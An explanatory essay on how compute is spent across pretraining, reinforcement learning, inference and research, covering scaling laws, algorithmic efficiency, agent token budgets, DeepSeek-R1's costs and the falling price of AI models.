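Jared Kaplan, who led OpenAI's scaling-law experiments in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the accompanying essay, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything the model learns afterwards from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

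OpenAI's models differ even more. The losses and Anthropic's scores below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the essay. The last column comes from Epoch AI's separate index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

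Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 gained 10 points on Anthropic's index with a loss 0.028 lower, while o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss. The two indexes agree closely, so the pattern does not depend on using Anthropic's own scale. Reinforcement learning is not the only cause of these gains, since o1 and o3 also use far more compute per answer. Epoch AI's entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet likewise allowed 64,000 tokens of reasoning.

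Progress in loss and in capability has also sped up at different times. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its capability index to April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was flat, and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, measures of capability did not accelerate nearly as much, according to Radar Digital. In a late 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist wrote that the 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, about two, in late 2025. The blogger suspects that both companies got the same boost from reinforcement learning, about a year apart.

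In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much of the progress in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, came from lower pretraining loss and how much came from other sources. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (confidence interval 35% to 75%), which suggests that about half of the progress came without any improvement in loss. The result was about the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text. He is not sure that the leading closed models follow the same pattern.

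### Anthropic's disclosure about training compute

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many used "considerably less" (quoted in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, later clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

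The statement applies only to "most" models, so the largest may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov, who has published detailed outside estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, probably did. The statement also covers only the training of released models, not failed runs or other experiments. And a smaller model can take little compute to train because it learned from a larger one. Nesov suspects this may have happened with Claude Opus 4.8, in which case its own FLOP count would understate the compute behind it.

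Outsiders had generally assumed higher figures. They usually estimate compute from the chips a company probably used or the price it charges per token, and each step needs assumptions. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the work of 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's disclosure, he halved his hardware estimate to 25,000 H100s and cut his estimate of active parameters per token from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also now thinks Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 does about half as many 16-bit operations per second, so the same hardware produces a smaller FLOP count.

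If training compute had grown fivefold each year from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2023, a run in early 2026 would have used 125 times as much, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than five times as much as GPT-4. The fivefold trend describes the largest runs, so these models do not disprove it, and Grok 4 had already used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. But a company could evidently reach the frontier with much smaller runs than the trend suggests.

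Such runs are also small next to Anthropic's budget. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You of Epoch AI in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 35 million H100-hours at 40% of the chip's peak 8-bit speed. At an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $100 million, or $200 million with 16-bit numbers. A single run at the limit would therefore take 1% or 2% of one quarter's spending.

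McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from algorithms, not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. If it does, its figures may not be typical of the industry.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

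Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. It is hard to measure over several years because models improve too much for one benchmark to compare them all. Weak models all score near 0% on a hard test, and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. To solve this, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) joined about 40 benchmarks into a single scale and placed about 200 models on it.

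Epoch AI, whose researchers worked on the paper with Google DeepMind, compares the method to chess ratings. Each model m gets a capability C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D and a slope k:

expected score = S(k_b × (C_m − D_b))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores about 0.5, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. Two models can be compared even if they were never run on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link their benchmarks. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.6 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

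The researchers then compared the capabilities with estimates of each model's training compute F. In simplified form, they asked how much of the rise came from compute and how much came with time t alone:

C = a × log F + g × t + constant

If capability rises by g each year at fixed compute, and by a for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute, a developer can match last year's level with less compute, and the logarithm of the reduction factor is g ÷ a. The estimated reduction was about sixfold a year, so a result that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP one year would take 10²⁵ the next.

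Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists an older estimate from Epoch AI of about 2.8 times a year, one from Gundlach and colleagues of about three, and a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The table combines a high and a low estimate with different growth rates for training compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

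| Growth in training compute per year | Effective compute, sixfold efficiency | Share from algorithms | Effective compute, threefold efficiency | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 100% | 3× | 100% |
| 3×, like the installed stock in 2025 | 18× | 62% | 9× | 50% |
| 5×, like the largest runs | 30× | 53% | 15× | 41% |

Over three years, sixfold annual gains multiply to a factor of 216. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2026 would then match one trained by early-2023 methods with about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. With threefold annual gains, the factor is only 27. The choice of estimate therefore changes how one explains recent progress.

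The sixfold figure probably includes gains that have little to do with training algorithms. The analysis credits software with all progress not explained by training compute, including gains from longer reasoning at inference, which uses more compute, and from tuning models to particular benchmarks. The figure could also be too low if outsiders overestimated the newest models' compute, because they would have credited compute with gains that came from algorithms. If they overestimated it by a factor of three, and the error built up evenly over three years, the true rate would be closer to nine than to six.

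### What efficient training does to demand for chips

Greater efficiency lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips, or use the chips it saves to train a stronger model or run more experiments. Anthropic's compute spending has grown fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to You. If most of Anthropic's released models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, training them can account for only a small part of the compute it buys.

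Experiments are one likely use. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that researchers and chips depend on each other, because an idea is worth little until someone has tested it. He used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI assistants make researchers four times as productive and the lab keeps the same chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. If research compute also quadruples, progress speeds up fourfold. Each extra chip is worth more when researchers have more ideas to test, so a lab whose staff become more productive has reason to buy more chips. An earlier METR report attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent research acceleration to AI. Tadepalli corrects for the growth of research compute and puts the share below 50%.

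The exponents are assumptions, although Tadepalli says that the main result does not depend on this formula. The argument connects algorithmic progress to compute purchases, a connection that FLOP counts of finished models don't capture. A better algorithm may reduce the compute needed for the next run, but finding it takes many experiments, which also use compute.

Companies can also use compute for reinforcement learning and inference, which improved o1 and o3 without a better base model. Scaling laws could then still drive chip purchases, with the compute spread across experiments, training after pretraining, and longer answers. The original laws offer less guidance on these uses, so a company that buys chips for reinforcement learning or inference needs separate evidence that more compute improves results there too.

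There is also a good case that giant pretraining runs still matter. In the announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited its 2026 model partly to ambitious investment in pretraining, though it also credited reinforcement learning. Raschka argues that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and later training helps the model use it. If so, reinforcement learning will improve a model more when its pretraining is better, and the fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 could lead to gains that current benchmarks do not reflect. Pachocki thinks a similar wave of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

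Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are less sure that better base models are necessary. They find it plausible that existing ones are good enough for reinforcement learning to produce a superhuman AI researcher. A company that believed this would have little reason to pay for a much larger pretraining run, unless it feared that a rival's base model would matter after all.

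Better algorithms also make a large run more valuable, because an improvement that triples effective compute applies to every FLOP in the run. Developers therefore need not use the savings to train smaller models. In his reply to backslashN, Nesov guessed that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has delayed to January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. His earlier estimate was four times as high, but even the new one is more than 15 times what most of the Claude models of 2026 needed.

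## Reasoning models from o1 onward

o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, yet they were much more capable, because OpenAI had found other ways to use compute. The September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad. In one chart, accuracy rose with the compute OpenAI had spent on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rose with the compute the finished model spent on each problem. Both sets of points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of compute added about the same number of percentage points. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders could see how accuracy grew but not what it cost.

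A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes. If it has to answer at once, a hard problem gets no more computation than an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps gives the model more computation before it answers, and it can read each step while working on the next. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to use those steps well, for instance by correcting its mistakes and trying another approach when the first one failed.

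Asking an ordinary model the same question many times achieves much less. GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME problems with one answer each, and 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. o1 solved 74.4% with one answer and 83.3% with the most common of 64. It reached 93% when a separate scoring model picked the best of 1,000 answers, about 16 times as many.

OpenAI wrote that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. Two months later, reports emerged that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI now had a reason to keep buying chips even without larger pretraining runs. It went on to increase its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

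### Many attempts and a way to choose

Game-playing programs used extra inference compute long before language models did. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives the example of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which reached a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves but only 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without searching. The best human players have ratings in the low 3,000s.

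Two papers measured similar gains for language models shortly before OpenAI released o1. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., July 2024) tested the simplest method, which is to give a model the same problem repeatedly. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open-weight DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

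If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The model's chance of fixing a bug on each attempt must have varied enormously from bug to bug. If it had been 15.9% for every bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them, but the model still failed on 44%. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and each tenfold increase in attempts then solves another group of harder ones. That would explain why the share of problems solved at least once often rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Brown and colleagues fitted this relationship with a formula like a scaling law, though the fit was looser than for pretraining loss.

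Making many attempts at a problem helps only if someone can pick out a correct one. A program's tests or a proof checker can do this automatically. For maths problems with no such checker, Brown and colleagues had to use majority votes or scoring models. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts, which took a hundred times the compute, raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the share for which these methods picked a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

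In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (August 2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues compared ways of using a fixed compute budget to solve competition maths problems with Google's PaLM 2. The model could revise one answer repeatedly, or produce several and search among them using a second model to score each step. Revision tended to suit easy problems, where the first answer was usually on the right track, and search suited hard ones. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they needed only about a quarter of the compute to match the usual approach, which is to pick the best of several independent answers. However, they judged difficulty from 2,048 sample answers to each problem and did not count that compute, so the saving in practice would be smaller.

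Snell and colleagues also tested whether inference could replace training, by comparing the small model with one about 14 times larger at equal total compute. The small model with extra time often won on easy and medium problems, but extra time hardly helped on the hardest ones, where the larger model was better. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters, given extra time, beat one with 405 billion on 500 maths problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found that the best inference method depended on the model and the difficulty of the problem. With the best method, performance kept rising with the compute budget.

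### Long agent runs

An agent can use far more compute than a chatbot, because it acts, reads the result and tries again. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how much more in *More compute, more capability* (2026), which covers 211 software tasks collected by METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The software data come from 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the hacking data from 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

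For each task, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. The relation was a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^0.7 to 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures are only rough orders of magnitude, because they rise roughly a thousandfold from a minute to an hour, while the fitted exponent implies a rise of at most 60 times. Token use also varies widely between tasks around the trend, which excludes tasks that no model solved.

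Models appear more capable when they have a larger token budget. AISI estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. That length was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The models' ability and reliability must also have limited them, because with 20 times the budget they completed tasks only about seven times as long. If tokens were the only limit, the tasks should have been at least 20 times as long.

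In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on public benchmarks. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models much larger inference budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. When a run grew too long for the model's memory, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. The table gives the average gain from exceeding the largest commonly used budget.

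| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

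The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already allow so many tokens. AISI found that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software results by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, using over 600 times as many tokens barely improved results. AISI suspects that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program, and a model has no such test for medical advice.

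The two large gains are less certain than they look. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the gains varied greatly between models. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, which a real user often cannot do. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this help and 8.3 without it.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, but their savings in tokens per task were uneven. Newer models also gained less from splitting a budget into ten attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with a single long run. Better models have therefore given users more reason to pay for long runs, at least on tasks like these.

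### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning for reasoning takes a great deal of inference because the model writes several answers to each problem. A checker marks the answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Khatri and colleagues typically used batches of 48 maths problems, with 16 answers to each. An answer could run to thousands of tokens but received only one mark, whereas pretraining gives the model an error signal for every token.

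Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that accuracy rises about half as steeply with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute. He measured the slopes of OpenAI's two charts for o1, assuming that each compute axis covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 fitted this estimate, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

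Ord concluded that reinforcement learning had improved models for little extra compute only because it started so small. Increasing it tenfold, from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, raises total training compute by only 9% and brings as large a gain as tripling the tokens in every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In early 2025, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero still used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, but by July xAI had reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining.

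The ScaleRL experiments, published the same month as Ord's estimate, give a more detailed picture. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They tested it on similar problems that they had held back, and fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate R:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it correctly predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

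These experiments did not vary how long the finished model could think, so they cannot test Ord's ratio directly, but they do cast doubt on reinforcement learning having one fixed slope. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the team's best recipe, ScaleRL. The formula then implies that four times the compute takes the model from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. After that, the curve soon flattens and more compute adds very little.

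The ceiling can move. With one recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, well beyond the 0.02 margin of error. Longer answers also raised it, although they slowed progress at first. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The straight line Ord drew through o1 and o3 may therefore combine several S-curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last. In that case, its slope partly reflects how fast OpenAI improved its methods, and further spending would improve performance only if those methods kept improving.

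Developers cannot yet predict the results of reinforcement learning as far ahead as those of pretraining. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from runs at least 10,000 times smaller, while the ScaleRL forecasts reached only two to three times beyond the fitted data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why longer forecasts are risky. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on maths problems in one run and on both maths and coding problems in another. They fitted a straight line (on a logarithmic scale) and an S-curve to the early results, and the two were often nearly indistinguishable within the fitted range. When the researchers nearly doubled the compute, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off. Forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for maths.

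Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports straight-line gains on the problems used in training and smooth gains on new ones. Meta measured compute in training steps and did not say how many FLOP each step took, so its curve does not show whether Ord's ratio holds at other companies.

One effect of reinforcement learning is to reduce the number of attempts a model needs. In most of their tests, Cheng and colleagues found that training raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. In such cases, the developer uses compute once, during training, to provide reliability that users would otherwise need repeated attempts to get. But training can also extend what a model can do. On one planning puzzle that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt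 and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

### When serving overtakes training

By the same rule that gave GPT-3's training compute, a model with N parameters takes about 6ND FLOP to train on D tokens and 2NT to serve T tokens. Serving therefore takes as much compute as training when

2NT = 6ND, or T = 3D

The size of the model cancels out, so any model trained on 10 trillion tokens reaches this point after serving 30 trillion. The table shows how many tasks that is for a model with 100 billion parameters, which would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The last row uses AISI's rough figure for a week of human work.

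| Task | Tokens | FLOP per task | Tasks until serving equals training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 10¹⁴ | 60 billion |
| Long chain of reasoning | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 3 billion |
| Week-long job done by an agent | 1 billion | 2 × 10²⁰ | 30,000 |

A service that gives a billion answers a day would reach this point in 60 days with short answers and in three days with long ones. The agent's job would take an H100 about 28 hours at peak speed, and considerably longer in practice.

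Several things shift the balance. If reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, serving overtakes training at 60 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion. Long texts make serving more expensive, because the model also has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, put the cost of a token at about

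2N + 2 × layers × width × length of the text so far

where width is the size of the network's attention output. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the second term matches the first at about 107,000 tokens. Agents often work with texts that long. On the other hand, much of an agent's token count is text that it reads again at every step, and providers can store the results of earlier readings instead of repeating the computation.

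How much a model will be used also determines whether extra inference is a good substitute for training. Snell and colleagues compared a small model with one 14 times larger, trained on the same number of tokens. The larger model takes 14 times as much compute to train and 14 times as much per token to run. If both models will serve only a tenth as many tokens as they trained on, the small one can use 404 times its normal compute per answer before its total compute matches the larger model's. The factor falls to 27 if they will serve three times as many tokens as they trained on, and to about 15 if they will serve 30 times as many. The larger model is therefore easier to justify for a popular service than for one with few users.

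A simple model shows how a developer might divide its compute. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate from 2023 that ten times the inference compute on a task improves results as much as 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. That can be written as

capability depends on X × y^s, with s between 0.48 and 1

where X is the training compute and y is the compute used per answer. For n answers, the total compute is X + ny. At the cheapest split, a small increase in capability costs the same whichever way the developer buys it, which means that

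ny = sX

Serving should then use about 50% to 100% as much compute as training. In this model, if the number of answers grows tenfold, the cheapest way to keep the same capability is to raise training compute by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 and use less compute on each answer.

Better methods of inference scaling, by contrast, make inference a better substitute for training, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips should move some of them from training to serving. The same rule gives training 68% of the compute when s is 0.48 and 50% when s is 1. The model leaves out the plateaus that inference scaling often reaches after a few orders of magnitude, so it cannot justify unlimited spending on each answer. It also leaves out research compute and assumes that the developer pays for both training and serving, whereas customers who pay by the token choose how much to spend on an answer.

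### A cost that grows with use

A developer pays for a training run once, however many customers it later has. Ord argues that the business therefore resembled software until reasoning models, with high costs up front and low costs for each extra user. Inference scaling adds a cost to every answer, and that cost per answer does not fall as sales grow. If each answer needs 100 times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks, so a company that wants to keep all its customers has to buy more chips or charge them more.

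Total demand for compute could rise considerably once agents can do week-long jobs, because customers may start to buy billion-token runs that nobody would have paid for when the agents failed. Each sale brings in revenue as it adds to the need for chips, whereas a company has to pay for a training run before it knows what the model will earn.

Efficiency gains can have the same effect. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues compare more efficient inference to the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who observed that using coal more efficiently led Britain to burn more of it. They expect the total compute and energy used for inference to keep growing even as inference becomes more efficient. As with price cuts, total compute grows only if use rises faster than the compute per task falls.

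In the short run, a company has only the chips it has already installed. A surge of customers who use long reasoning leaves fewer chips for the next training run, so the company has reason to economise. Meta wanted to offer reasoning to billions of people, so it penalised Muse Spark for long thinking during reinforcement learning. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again and improved further.

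Developers can also use inference to train the next model, by letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best answers and training a new model to give them directly. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by repeatedly training its network to predict the moves it had found by searching. Ord mentions reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to produce training data for o3. Repeating the cycle might not work as well for language models as it did for Go, because many of their tasks have no outcome as clear as winning or losing. Where it does work, developers use more compute before the model's release and less on reasoning for each answer afterwards.

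## DeepSeek-R1 and the falling price of AI models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, announced four months earlier. Anyone could download R1's parameters, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes it as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. If good models had become that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer chips than they were ordering. But they might need more if the low prices attracted enough new uses.

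DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a base model it had released a month earlier. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, its researchers first trained a trial version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without any worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the researchers compared each answer's reward r, for being correct and in the right format, with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

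Training made answers that scored above the group average more likely. The usual method trains a second neural network to judge answers, and using the group average instead saves compute. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer as it learned to check its work. Each answer therefore used a lot of compute, even though the model was cheap to train.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and another round of reinforcement learning. It also used 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and released those too.

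### What the training cost

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. That assumes a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000, so teaching V3 to reason added only about 5% to the cost.

Those figures are plausible for the final training runs. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied ordinary scaling formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. The same formulas give V3's training compute as 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a seventh of the usual estimate for GPT-4. V3 saves compute because it uses only a small part of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

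DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. The R1 figure also leaves out experiments with a smaller model on older chips. Such trials can use a lot of computing time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on an American open model, describes a test of four learning rates for a single stage of training, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took almost 37,000 chip-hours, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for R1.

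The cost of owning the chips is missing too. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, despite American export controls. He could not confirm the number. If it is right, together they could have done V3's training in about 56 hours, leaving DeepSeek plenty of compute for research.

Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was to be expected. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute. Together, these guesses imply that V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as those models. If they cost $40 million, that would be $5 million, close to DeepSeek's figure. Amodei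 runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down the achievement, but his fourfold rate is within the range of other estimates of algorithmic progress.

### Nvidia's shares and the spending that followed

NBC DFW reported that DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store and "roiled U.S. markets". Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Amodei called the fall "baffling" because he expected companies to use any savings to train better models.

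Chip purchases kept growing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that the four largest American cloud companies planned about $325 billion of capital expenditure for 2025. They spent $359 billion. Worldwide spending on AI chips rose 63% that year, and the computing power sold roughly tripled because each dollar also bought more performance.

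Investors who sold Nvidia shares because they expected cheap models to cut chip orders were therefore wrong about the next two years. This doesn't show that DeepSeek caused the increase, because large data centres take about two years to build and much of the 2025 spending would have gone ahead anyway. The 2026 budgets are a better test of how cheap models affect spending, because companies set them after a year of competition from cheap open models. Those budgets still rose by 81%, though the companies had other reasons to spend more.

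### The commoditisation argument

Cheap models could increase demand for chips by making models interchangeable. The argument has three steps:

1. Rivals match a new model within months.
2. Customers can switch, so the price of that level of capability falls.
3. Suppliers can no longer charge much for the model itself, so they compete by using more compute per answer, serving more tokens or building better products.

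If all three hold, a company needs more chips even when its model is no better than anyone else's.

There is good evidence that rivals catch up within months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Raschka compared models using scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. He calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, and that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on its own index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

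The lag is longer on some tests. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months that October. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* estimated four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, likely in part because developers of open models tune them to the public tests. If so, a lag of three months makes open models look more interchangeable with frontier models than they are.

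It is less clear whether the lag has shrunk since R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which also uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts V3 almost 10 months behind in December 2024 and the best open models of mid-2026 only 2 to 3.5 months behind. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* rates V3 much higher, about level with GPT-4o, then seven months old. The LessWrong post finds the smallest lag around R1's release. That would fit Amodei's view that reasoning models were unusually easy to copy in early 2025, when a little reinforcement learning still brought large gains.

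### How fast prices have fallen

Prices have fallen on every measure, but at very different rates.

| What the price buys | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| Tokens from the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 | About 32-fold |
| A fixed score on a benchmark | 5- to 10-fold |
| Tokens at constant quality, weighted by use | 3.4-fold |
| Tokens from the median model on sale, whatever its quality | About 4-fold |

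In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found the highest rate, a thousandfold fall over two years. They tracked the cheapest model at each moment, even if few customers used it. The benchmark estimate, from Gundlach and colleagues, also counts how many tokens a model needs, which makes the fall smaller because reasoning models write much more. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to the models that people buy, many of which are expensive. The last row is based on *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), in which the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 three years later.

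Closed models rarely get cheaper once they are on sale. Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from many companies, and found that the list prices of existing models barely moved in the eight weeks after R1's release. The price of a given level of quality fell because new models offered more for the money and customers switched to them. Some prices even rose, as when DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash in August 2026 after a cheap launch.

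Open models come much closer to ordinary price competition because any company with enough chips can serve them. Demirer and colleagues found that by late 2025, at least ten companies were selling access to each of 14 open models. Weighted by use, prices changed in 10.5% of weeks for open models, compared with 0.9% for closed models.

A closed model that falls behind loses customers while its price stays the same. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a leading model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period, and newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of what it loses. This gives developers a strong reason to train the next model quickly. When last year's models become commodities, demand for compute can therefore increase for training as well as inference.

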